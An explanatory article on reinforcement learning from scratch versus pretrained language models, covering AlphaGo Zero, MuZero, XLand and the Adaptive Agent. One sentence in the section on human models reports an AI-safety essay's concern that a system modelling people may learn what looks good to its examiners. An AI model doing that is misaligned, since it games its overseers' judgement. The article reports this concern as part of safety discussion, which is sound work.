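# Learning from scratch as a route to general AI, and its displacement by pretrained language models after GPT-3

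## Learning from reward and learning from human text

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by trial and error. The system's actions bring more or less reward, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. In the 2010s, leading laboratories treated RL as a main route to general AI, meaning AI that can do most of the tasks people can. They planned to start with a neural network with random settings and train it in games and simulated worlds using only reward. OpenAI built Gym, a standard set of game environments, and then Universe, an attempt to turn the internet into a game that an RL system could play. As the essay *The Second Half* reconstructs the reasoning, once every digital world had been turned into a game, good RL algorithms would solve it, and the result would be a general digital intelligence.

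After 2020 the field largely stopped trying to develop general intelligence from reward alone, and most of that effort moved to large language models, which learn first from text that people wrote. People who took part still disagree about the change. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who worked on Universe, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the years of RL on games were "a misstep" (*Andrej Karpathy*). Richard Sutton, who invented many of the main RL techniques, told Patel that language models start in the wrong place (*Richard Sutton*). Much of the disagreement is about what each kind of training gives a system to learn from, and a game with five squares can show the difference.

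### A game with five squares

A simple game is played in a corridor of five squares, with a coin on the rightmost square and a pit on the leftmost. A counter starts in the middle and moves one square left or right at a time until it reaches either end. The program that moves the counter is the agent. The corridor and the rules for what follows each move make up the environment. After every move, the environment returns an observation (here, the number of the square) and a reward, which is 1 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise. The agent's rule for choosing moves is its policy. In this game, the policy consists of three numbers, the chances of going right from each inner square. In modern systems, the policy is a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters.

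The return is the sum of the rewards in one complete game, or episode. Since chance plays a part, the agent aims at the expected return, the average over many games from the same start. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey, writes it as

$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\,\middle|\,s_0\right]$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state, $a_t$ the action at step $t$, $R$ the reward and $\pi$ the policy. If the counter moves left or right with equal chance, $V$ from the middle square is 0.5. If it goes right four times out of five, $V$ is about 0.94. Training is a search for changes to the policy that push this number up.

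The agent isn't told that it should move right. In the simplest methods, it plays a game and, if the game ends well, raises the probability of every move it made. Suppose it moves left, right, right, right and reaches the coin. All four moves become more likely, including the pointless first one. Every winning game contains two more moves to the right than to the left, so the error averages out, but this takes more games. Karpathy described the same defect to Patel for RL on mathematics problems, where one correct answer raises the probability of every step that preceded it, including the mistaken ones. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw".

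Longer games make learning from reward harder. If the corridor is longer, with the coin a thousand squares from the pit, and the counter starts one square from the pit, a random policy reaches the coin in one game out of a thousand and gets no reward in the other 999. Researchers call such a reward sparse. Karpathy's Universe project, which aimed to build an agent that operated web pages by keyboard and mouse, had this problem because random clicking almost never earned a reward.

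In two-player games, self-play removes the need to supply opponents of increasing strength. The agent plays against a copy or an earlier version of itself, so it wins about half its games even as a beginner, and its opponents improve as it does.

### Predicting the next token

A language model starts from random weights too, but its first stage of training, pretraining, uses no game or reward. Software cuts human text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token the human writer used, and training changes the weights slightly to reduce this penalty. The process repeats for each token that follows. Murphy classes this as self-supervised learning because the correct answers come from the text itself, not from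 human labels.

OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, a network with 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier language model that used all its weights on every token. A user could give it a task by writing an instruction or a few examples, without changing the weights.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) quantifies the gap between the two training signals. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so identifying one takes about 16 bits of information, which is the most a model can learn from a token at the start of pretraining. Later, when the model can predict most text fairly well, a token still provides about 3 bits. A win-or-lose episode provides at most one bit, however long it lasts, and provides the full bit only if the agent wins half the time. In the short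 corridor, the random policy gets the full bit per game, while the policy that wins 94% of the time gets about a third of a bit because its wins are mostly predictable.

RL on language models provides even less information for the computation used, because each episode is a long written chain of reasoning. At more than 10,000 tokens per episode, the model receives less than 0.0001 bits per token. On the longest tasks of 2025, with perhaps a million tokens each, RL provided roughly a millionth of the information that pretraining provided for the same computation.

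These figures are upper limits, and a system may learn much less from either source. Designers can also put more information into the reward signal by giving partial credit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative acknowledges that some bits are more useful than others, since whether an attempt succeeded always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment rarely matters.

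DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, the best-known system of the from-scratch era, received a single reward per game of Go, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but its network also had a training target at every move. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how the program searched ahead through possible continuations before each move. Training then pulled the network's move probabilities towards the better ones that the search produced. The training signal can therefore be dense even when the reward is sparse. But the search needs an exact simulator, which is available for Go but not for a web page or a kitchen. The information argument therefore applies most strongly to RL in open-ended settings, where a general agent would have to work.

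Learning from reward also lets an agent test its guesses, because its actions change what it sees next, whereas pretraining text stays the same whatever the model predicts. Sutton complained to Patel that a pretrained model learns what a person did in a given situation, but never learns what would have happened to the model itself. However, the text may record something that a person spent years finding out, and the model can learn it without repeating that work.

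### Where human information gets in

In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's public account of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) described a long-standing ambition to reach superhuman performance "with no human input". No system has quite done that. People can put information into a learning system at several points, and a project that removes human input at one point usually keeps it at others.

| Entry point | What people supply |
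|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Records of people doing the task, such as expert games |
| Text | Human writing on any subject, related to the task or not |
| Rules | An exact account of the legal actions and what each one leads to |
| Reward | A decision about what counts as success, or human verdicts on single results |
| Choice of tasks | The games, worlds or problems the system meets, and sometimes their order |
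| Measured data | Readings of the physical world, such as laboratory measurements of molecules |
| Network design | An architecture and an input format that suit the problem |

AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from demonstrations and reward. Its designers built it for Go alone, gave it the rules, and handcrafted the inputs to its network.

AlphaGo Zero did without the demonstrations and the handcrafted inputs and kept the rest.

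GPT-3 learned from an enormous amount of text and used neither reward nor the rules of any game. It also relied on its designers' choices about the network and which text to collect.

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that remained in AlphaGo Zero. The program had the complete rules, which it used to simulate positions during search. It used Tromp-Taylor scoring, which the team chose because the scoring rules people use are not well defined when a game stops early. Its input had the shape of a 19 × 19 board, and its training procedure exploited the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position makes no difference to play. The team also borrowed the network's architecture from image recognition. None of this tells the program which moves are good, so the phrase "without human knowledge" in their title is fair as a description of strategy, though it would be misleading as a description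 of the whole project. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, planned with a learned substitute for the rules.

When an algorithm generates the worlds an agent trains in, people contribute the design of those worlds rather than examples to learn from. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a vast number of generated games in XLand, a family of simulated 3D playgrounds. An algorithm assembled each game's goals from simple relations that people had chosen, such as being near, on, seeing or holding something. An agent earns reward at each moment when its goal holds. Hide and seek needs only one relation for each player: the seeker must see the hider, and the hider must avoid being seen.

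### Human data, human models and other minds

The claim that a system uses "no human data" often appears with two other claims that it does not imply. "No human data" usually means that no record of what people did or wrote was used in training. "No models of humans" means that nothing inside the finished system predicts how people think, behave or judge. "No models of other minds" is stricter, since it rules out any representation of what another agent, human or artificial, is trying to do.

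AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but it still predicts human moves to some extent, because people are also looking for good moves. Silver and colleagues tested how often the move its network ranked highest was the one a human professional had played, and ran the same test on a network of identical design trained on human games. The network trained on human games matched the professionals more often, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it after less than a day of training. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, before settling on variants that nobody had known. It is still a limited model of people, because nothing in its training could have taught it the mistakes a tired player makes.

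*Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay on AI safety, argues for caution about systems that model people, partly because such a system may learn what looks good to its examiners. It judges an AI trained in a procedurally generated world "significantly less likely" to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. This claim about likelihood should be kept modest because, as the essay notes, even abstract puzzles carry some information about the people who designed them. Human data can also contain very little information about humans. For example, a network trained on measurements of molecules depends on the work of many chemists but learns very little about them.

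Leaving humans out of an agent's training is easier than leaving out other minds altogether. Players in XLand see their own goal but not the goals of the players around them, and Stooke and colleagues list theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and want, among the skills the games call for. This does not show that their agents acquired it. But in any world with rivals or partners, an agent has an incentive to guess what they will do, even if they are all software.

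### RL after language models

Laboratories stopped treating learning from scratch, in which a randomly initialised model learns from reward, as the favoured route to general AI. They continued to use reinforcement learning (RL) as a later stage in training language models.

Raschka's *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* gives the conventional order as pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and then alignment, typically by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A freshly pretrained model continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Supervised fine-tuning trains it further on examples of good replies. In RLHF, people then compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The reward model is therefore a model of human approval, and reinforcement learning adjusts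 the language model until its answers score well on it. OpenAI described this method in its InstructGPT paper and used it for the first ChatGPT.

From about 2024, laboratories added large amounts of RL with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as comparison with the known answer to a mathematics problem, replaces human judgement. This work produced OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. The task has the same formal structure as the corridor, with tokens as the moves and a correct answer as the coin, but training now starts from a pretrained model. The model's built-in preference, or prior, already favours sensible steps, so it can get some answers right before RL begins. This is like starting the counter close enough to the coin in the long corridor for ordinary play to reach it.

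Sutton rejects even this arrangement. He told Patel that a prior has to be a first guess about some truth, and that predicting text provides no such truth. He and his former student Khurram Javed have since founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience rather than from people, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

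## The case for self-play: AlphaZero and MuZero

Learning from scratch had produced strong results before pretrained language models displaced it. Between 2016 and 2019 DeepMind built four game-playing programs: AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero. Each used less human knowledge than the one before without playing any worse.

In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues argued for self-play on the grounds that expert data is "often expensive, unreliable, or simply unavailable", and that copying experts may limit how good a system can get. A program that plays itself can produce as many games as its computers have time for. Silver and Hassabis described the technique as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Ioannis Antonoglou, who co-led the work on MuZero, said in Sequoia Capital's interview *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou* that the team didn't need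 human experts because it already had "the most competent Go player in the world" and could train on that player's games.

### From human games to none

The original AlphaGo first learned from people. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the expert's move, which it did correctly 57% of the time. A copy of this network then improved by RL against its own earlier versions, until it beat the original in more than 80% of games. A separate value network learned to estimate which side would win from a given position. The finished program won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Inside AlphaGo's search, though, the network trained only on human moves worked better than the stronger RL-trained copy.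 The team guessed that people consider a wider range of promising moves.

AlphaGo Zero trained without the human games used for earlier versions. After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. In a commentary quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), the computer scientist Satinder Singh took this to suggest that RL systems "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise".

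The 100–0 score does not cleanly test that, because the network design had also changed. Silver and colleagues compared network designs on the same training data. A newer type of network added over 600 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. A 200-point lead on that scale means winning about three games in four.

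AlphaGo Master makes a better comparison, since it had the same architecture and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11 after 40 days of training. Master also kept some handcrafted inputs, so even this match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games. The result is still good evidence that a Go program doesn't need human games.

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) then removed most of the features that tied the method to Go. AlphaZero no longer used the board's symmetries, which chess lacks because pawns only move forward. It also allowed for draws and used the same settings for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), except that the amount of random exploration depended on the typical number of legal moves. People still supplied the rules of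 each game and an input format based on them.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, and Elmo, a champion shogi program, in under two. In 100-game matches, it beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, 60–40. Chess programmers had spent decades refining their programs' rules for judging positions, and AlphaZero used none of them. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed the search towards the most promising moves. But it used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate training games, so the four hours of chess training would have taken a single chip more than two years.

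### How MuZero plans without the rules

AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out the position after each imagined move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero, introduced by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules in this search with a learned dynamics model, a network that predicts what follows from an action. MuZero still played its training games in the real environment, which determined the legal moves at each turn and the winner at the end.

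MuZero consists of three functions, each a neural network, which train together:

$$s^0 = h_\theta(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f_\theta(s^k)$$

The representation network $h$ turns the observations so far, such as recent screens of a video game, into a hidden state $s^0$, which is an array of numbers. The dynamics network $g$ takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and predicts the immediate reward $r$ and the next hidden state. The prediction network $f$ takes a hidden state and outputs a probability for each action, $\mathbf{p}$, and a value $v$, an estimate of the return from that state. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the weights of all three networks.

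MuZero is trained only to predict reward, value and policy, so its hidden state doesn't have to resemble a board or a screen and can leave out a moving background that never affects the score. Earlier learned models often tried to predict every pixel, which wasted computation on irrelevant detail and made planning too slow.

Before each move, MuZero runs a tree search, with 800 simulations in board games and 50 in Atari games. A simulation starts from the current state and follows imagined actions until it reaches a state that the search has not visited yet. At each state along the way, it picks the action with the highest score:

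$$a = \arg\max_a\left[Q(s,a) + P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}\left(c_1 + \log\frac{\sum_b N(s,b)+c_2+1}{c_2}\right)\right]$$

$Q$ is the average value the search has found for the action, $P$ is the probability the network initially gave it, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. Everything after $Q$ is an exploration bonus, which is larger for actions with a higher $P$ and shrinks as the search tries them more often. The constants are $c_1 = 1.25$ and $c_2 = 19{,}652$, so the logarithm hardly matters until a state has had thousands of visits.

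Suppose that a search in a board game has made 16 visits to three possible moves, with values running from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win:

| Move | Visits $N$ | Average value $Q$ | Network's probability $P$ | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| B | 5 | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| C | 1 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The bonus for C is $0.2 \times \sqrt{16}/(1+1) \times 1.25 = 0.50$. The search therefore tries C next, even though C has the lowest average. That average is weak evidence because it comes from a single visit. The dynamics network computes the new hidden state, and the prediction network evaluates it. If the value is 0.20, C's average falls to 0.30 and its score to about 0.64, and the next simulation goes to A.

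After the simulations, MuZero chooses its real move with probabilities based on the visit counts. If moves A, B and C received 600, 150 and 50 visits, the search probabilities are 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06, compared with the network's original 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The network then learns to match the search probabilities, as in AlphaGo Zero.

To train, MuZero takes a position from a stored game and feeds the next five real actions through the dynamics network. At each step it compares its predictions with three targets. The policy target $\pi$ is the set of search probabilities, and the reward target $u$ is the reward that the game really gave. The value target $z$ is the final result in board games. Atari games can last half an hour, so there MuZero adds up the rewards of the next ten steps and then uses the search's own estimate $\nu$ for the rest:

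$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

Here $n$ is 10, and $\gamma$ is 0.997, which makes later rewards count slightly less. The total error to reduce is

$$l_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{5}\left[l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k_t) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k_t) + l^p(\pi_{t+k}, \mathbf{p}^k_t)\right] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where each $l$ measures one kind of prediction error and the last term discourages very large weights.

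### What MuZero achieved

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, with less computation for each position. In Go, planning with its learned model worked as well as planning with the exact rules, even when Schrittwieser and colleagues ran the search for about 100 times longer than in training.

The Atari games were a different kind of test because earlier planning programs had played them badly. R2D2 and LASER, the strongest earlier agents for the amounts of data they each used, learned without a model of the game. Scores are usually scaled so that random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%.

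| Agent | Frames of play per game | Median over 57 games | Mean over 57 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| LASER | 200 million | 431% | not given |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |

MuZero Reanalyze is a version of MuZero that searches old games again with its latest network to learn more from the same experience.

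Despite these averages, MuZero failed completely at some games. It scored 0 at both *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall!*, where the human scores were 4,753 and 6,464. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the player has to get past several hazards to reach a key before scoring anything, so the game resembles the long corridor with a distant coin. Planning helps little, because a model trained without any examples of reward has no basis for predicting one.

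Search also mattered less in Atari than in Go. The benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations per move, and the trained network played well with almost no search. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that this was because the learned model was less accurate in Atari. But search made a large difference during training. When they replaced search with a standard model-free method in *Ms. Pac-Man*, the agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

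The work appeared in *Nature* in December 2020 as *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020). According to its abstract, the dynamics of real-world problems are often complex and unknown, so a planner that could learn them looked very promising. Kahn (2020) reported in *DeepMind unveils new details of game-mastering A.I* that DeepMind had described the program to the press as a big step towards AI for complicated and uncertain real situations.

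### "Reward is enough"

*Reward is enough* (2021), by the DeepMind researchers Silver, Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, made the much broader proposal that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. It argued that even a simple goal requires many abilities in a rich enough world. A squirrel that acts only to avoid hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it put them and mislead thieves. An agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might need to understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually build a corporation.

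Advocates of learning from scratch used Go as their main example. Researchers had once treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and struggled to combine the solutions. AlphaZero was trained only to win, and it learned all of these skills together.

"Reward is Enough" makes two claims, and the second is much riskier. The first is a hypothesis about how to understand intelligence, and it doesn't depend on how intelligence is built. The second is a conjecture that powerful RL agents placed in complex environments would in practice develop general intelligence, though the paper gives no guarantee of how much experience this would take. The paper cites GPT-3 but argues that prediction alone could not be enough because it provides no principle for choosing actions.

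Herbert Roitblat replied in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the thesis was "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and that its defenders had repeated it instead of offering specific evidence. He had a point, since almost any behaviour can be described afterwards as maximising some reward. Silver and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They agreed that a designer could choose a reward to produce any given behaviour, but made the stronger claim that many abilities would arise as by-products of one simple reward. That claim can be tested, but in 2021 the supporting cases were board games, Atari and robots that grasp objects. Silver and colleagues admitted that all of these were far narrower than the environments natural intelligence faces.

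Peter Vamplew and colleagues objected more specifically to the assumption that reward can be a single number. They argued this in a journal reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, and in a shorter post for AI safety readers, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022), *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*. They favour vector rewards, which keep a separate number for each objective. One number can represent a weighted mixture of goals, as Silver and colleagues had written, but somebody has to choose the weights. A kitchen robot with a single reward needs a fixed weighting of clean plates against broken ones, whereas separate scores would let its owner change the balance later. This seems a stronger objection to the safety of such an agent than to its capability, given how well AlphaZero played with one number per game.

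### Limits visible at the time

AlphaZero's method was general, but the team trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on RL and games, points out that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. MuZero likewise had to learn each Atari game separately. DeepMind later tried to train a single agent across many games in XLand. Self-play also left weaknesses within a single game. Antonoglou told Sequoia Capital that AlphaZero had fixed AlphaGo's blind spots, but researchers later found ways to defeat superhuman Go programs.

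All these programs also received a predefined reward. The rules of Go determine who won, and an Atari game displays a score. Most useful work has no equivalent measure. In *Reward is enough*, a kitchen robot's reward for cleanliness depends on occasional human inspection, and a person can't inspect a kitchen millions of times.

OpenAI Five took RL into Dota 2, a more complicated video game in which teams battle each other. Its five agents started from random weights and learned by self-play. In April 2019 they beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI's paper *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes ten months of training, in which the system accumulated roughly 45,000 years of play. OpenAI Five is probably the best evidence from the period that self-play could cope with hidden information, long games and teamwork. But OpenAI had restricted the game to 17 of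 its more than 100 characters. Its engineers had also designed a reward that gave partial credit for achievements such as collecting gold, so the agents didn't have to learn what was worth doing from wins alone.

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II, went back to human data. It was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* by Vinyals and colleagues. Its networks first learned to imitate replays of human games, and during RL a penalty kept them from drifting too far from human play. Reward in StarCraft is very sparse, because a player makes thousands of small decisions before finding out whether a strategy works. Versions without the human data were much weaker. The original AlphaGo was also trained by imitation followed by RL, and laboratories now train language models in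 a similar way.

Another obvious weakness was the amount of experience MuZero needed. At normal speed, its 20 billion frames amount to more than ten years of continuous play for each Atari game, and even the 200 million frames of MuZero Reanalyze amount to about 39 days. In 2021 Ye and colleagues addressed this in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* with EfficientZero, a system built on MuZero. With about two hours of play per game, its median score over 26 games was above the human level. One of the main changes was an extra training target, which required the hidden state the model predicted to match the one it computed after seeing the real next screen. This let the agent learn from every step, even without a reward.

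EfficientZero showed that much of the wasted data was due to the algorithm and could be fixed. It was weaker evidence that a general agent was within reach, because each game still needed its own network, and the 26 Atari games in its benchmark did not include *Montezuma's Revenge* or *Pitfall!*.

### What became of the methods

MuZero found uses outside games, but they were specialised. Antonoglou told Sequoia Capital that YouTube had used it for video compression, that a version of Tesla's self-driving system had incorporated it, and that it had helped to develop an AI pilot. Later papers cited in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) adapted the method to environments with chance events, which the original couldn't model, and to learning Atari games from limited data. DeepMind also applied AlphaZero's approach to mathematics in AlphaTensor and AlphaProof.

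AlphaZero's training loop, in which the policy learns to imitate the results of its own search, was the idea that spread most widely. Antonoglou described researchers trying the same thing with language models. A pretrained model produces several answers, a reward model or the language model itself evaluates them, and training makes the best ones more likely.

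## The case for generated worlds: XLand and the Adaptive Agent

AlphaZero and MuZero needed a new network for every game. DeepMind responded by generating so many games that a single network could not learn them one by one. An agent trained on millions of different tasks does best by learning skills that carry over between them, and those skills might also work on tasks it has never seen. No team could write that many tasks by hand, so a program has to generate them. Their order matters because an agent learns nothing from a task it always fails and little from one it has mastered.

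In an automatic curriculum, an algorithm uses the agent's own results to choose the order of training tasks. Self-play provides such a curriculum through competition. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2020), OpenAI's agents learned through self-play to use objects as tools, though they only played hide-and-seek. In 2019 Jeff Clune proposed a broader plan, "AI-generating algorithms", in which algorithms would do much of the work of producing general AI. Two of its pillars are learning how to learn and generating training tasks automatically. DeepMind's XLand projects first tried generating tasks automatically, then combined this with learning how to learn.

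### How XLand builds a task

A task in XLand consists of a world, a game and the other players. To make a world, an algorithm lays floor tiles and ramps on a grid and adds cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Stooke and colleagues estimated that a nine-by-nine grid allows more than $10^{16}$ usable layouts. Each player carries one of two gadgets. The first freezes an object in place for five seconds, and the second removes an object or a player for three seconds and then returns it to its starting point.

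The game gives each player a goal, made up of predicates: statements such as "I am holding the purple sphere" that are true or false at a given moment. Predicates joined by "and" form an option, and options joined by "or" form the goal. The reward at each step is

$$r(s)=\max_i\,\min_j\,\phi_{ij}(s)$$

where $\phi_{ij}(s)$ is 1 if predicate $j$ of option $i$ is true in state $s$, and 0 if it is false. One goal might be to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or to be near the yellow sphere while seeing an opponent. An agent that holds the purple sphere far from the yellow one gets nothing, because neither option is complete. When it reaches the yellow sphere, the first option becomes true and the agent earns 1 at every step for as long as it stays there. A task lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, so 900 is the most it can earn. With about 200 predicates, and goals of three options with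 three predicates each, there are more than $10^{37}$ different two-player games.

The other players can change what the agent should do even when the world and the game stay the same. Suppose the agent and another player each want to hold either a purple or a yellow sphere. If the other player takes the purple sphere and leaves, the agent should fetch the yellow one. If the other player removes the agent on sight, the agent should first keep out of view.

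### Why a fixed set of tasks failed

Stooke and colleagues found that RL on a fixed distribution of tasks did not produce a capable agent. For any given agent, many of the tasks were too easy or too hard to teach it anything. Their remedy, dynamic task generation, tests each proposed task before the agent trains on it. The agent plays the task ten times, and so does a control player that acts at random. With thresholds that Stooke and colleagues give as examples, a task enters training only if it meets three conditions:

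- The random player averages less than 5 points.
- The agent beats the random player by at least 2 points in all ten attempts.
- The agent never scores more than 450.

A task on which the agent scores between 20 and 200 would pass the test, but it would fail once the agent could score 500.

The best thresholds change as the agent improves, so the system adjusts them as well. It trains several agents at once with different thresholds, periodically replaces a weaker agent with a copy of a stronger one, and slightly changes the copy's thresholds.

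The team repeated the whole process for five generations. New agents began by partly imitating the best agent of the previous generation, which also joined the pool of opponents and partners. The first two generations used self reward-play, in which an agent earned reward for reaching its goal, then for undoing it, then for reaching it again. The ordinary reward discourages experimenting because an agent that changes things risks losing reward it already has, and self reward-play removed that risk.

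Tests with parts of the method removed support the claim about fixed distributions. Early in training, after 16 billion steps, an agent trained with the full method earned some reward on 84% of tasks. Without self reward-play and dynamic task generation, the agent learned nothing useful. In later generations, when agents could already imitate a competent teacher, removing dynamic task generation alone still cut performance by about 65%.

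### What the XLand agent could do

Raw scores in XLand are hard to compare because some tasks offer far more reward than others. Stooke and colleagues therefore divided each score by an estimate of the best that any of their trained agents could achieve on that task. On the held-out test tasks, the final agent reached at least 82% of this benchmark on nine tasks in ten, and its median was 112%. It earned some reward on 95% of the tasks, and the team judged the rest impossible even for a person. Earning some reward is a weak test, though, because a single rewarded step out of 900 is enough.

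The team also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag, and kept them out of training. In hide and seek, the fourth-generation agent dodged at random, while the fifth-generation agent moved away from the seeker and often put a ramp between them. In another task, the agent had to reach a pyramid on a ledge in a world without ramps, a kind of world the training generator never produced. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place and walked up it. This may have been luck followed by a sensible response, since the agent failed the tasks that required several ramps.

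Other failures also involved situations missing from the training worlds. The agent fell into a chasm it could not get out of, because no training world contained an inescapable place. It also failed to lead another player to a particular floor, even though that player was following it. Stooke and colleagues attributed this failure to a lack of theory of mind.

A little more training fixed many of these failures. On a range of the hand-written tasks, the agent scored 39% of the theoretical maximum without practice. After 100 million further steps on each task, about half an hour of computing, it scored 77%. New agents trained from random weights on the same tasks for the same time scored 9% and mostly earned nothing. The original agent even learned to lead its follower in an easy version of that task. Broad training in generated games had clearly helped it learn new tasks faster, at least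 within XLand.

### From one attempt to several

The 2021 agent could learn a new task only by changing its weights, but DeepMind designed its next agent to learn while it played. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) introduced this agent as the Adaptive Agent, or AdA. AdA attempts the same task several times, and these attempts, called trials, make up an episode. The world resets between trials, but AdA remembers the earlier ones.

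One test task shows why a player may need more than one attempt. The world contains three spheres, and picking up the right one creates the object that the player needs. A trial lasts ten seconds, long enough to reach only one sphere, so even a perfect player succeeds on a single trial only a third of the time. With two trials, a player that remembers the first succeeds on the second two thirds of the time. With three trials, a player that remembers the first two always succeeds on the third.

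The team added production rules to XLand to make tasks that require discovery. A rule has a condition, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube, and a list of new objects. When the condition becomes true, the objects in the condition vanish and the new ones appear. The game may hide some or all of the rules from the player, who then has to find them by experiment.

A program generates each task backwards, first picking a goal and then adding a chain of one to four rules that the player must trigger to create the objects in the goal. It also adds irrelevant objects and dead-end rules, which can use up something the player needs and make the task impossible for the rest of the trial. The main training pool combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games, making 25 billion tasks.

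### A production-rule task, trial by trial

In a test task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the player has to hold a black cube, but the world contains none. There are two hidden rules. One creates the cube, and the other destroys objects needed to make it. Suppose the rules are these:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Yellow sphere near purple pyramid | Both vanish and a black cube appears |
| Yellow sphere near black pyramid | Both vanish |

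Suppose also that each trial lasts 40 seconds, which is 300 steps for AdA. In the first trial, the agent carries the yellow sphere to the black pyramid. Both disappear, nothing can now produce a black cube, and the agent scores 0. In the second trial, it tries the purple pyramid instead. It holds the cube by step 200 and earns reward for the remaining 100 steps. In the third, it goes directly to the right pair, has the cube by step 90 and scores 210. Across the three trials, the network's weights stay fixed and only the contents of its memory change.

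Bauer and colleagues saw this pattern in the real task. With one or two trials, AdA tried different combinations and found either the solution or the dead end. With more, it took shorter routes, and after eight trials its score was close to that of a version fine-tuned on the test tasks.

The agent learns this behaviour through meta-reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning changes the network's weights slowly, over a vast number of tasks, to increase the reward from whole episodes. A network that uses its early trials to find a task's rules gets more reward in later trials, so training favours networks whose memory works as a fast learning procedure.

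### How AdA works

AdA acts 7.5 times a second. At each step it receives a small image of what is in front of it, its goal, any visible rules, its previous action and its previous reward. The 2021 agent did not receive its reward as an input, so it had to infer from what it saw whether it had succeeded.

The agent's memory is a Transformer, the type of network used in language models. Each of its six layers stores its results from the last 300 steps. Those results already contain information about earlier steps, so the memory can in principle reach back 1,800 steps, or four minutes. A plain recurrent network, which has to compress the past into one fixed-size state, could not adapt to the tasks, but adding a mechanism for looking up stored memories recovered most of the difference between it and the Transformer.

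The RL algorithm, Muesli, is closely related to MuZero and trains a dynamics model in much the same way. The model uses the Transformer's output to predict rewards, values and action probabilities for the current step and the next four.

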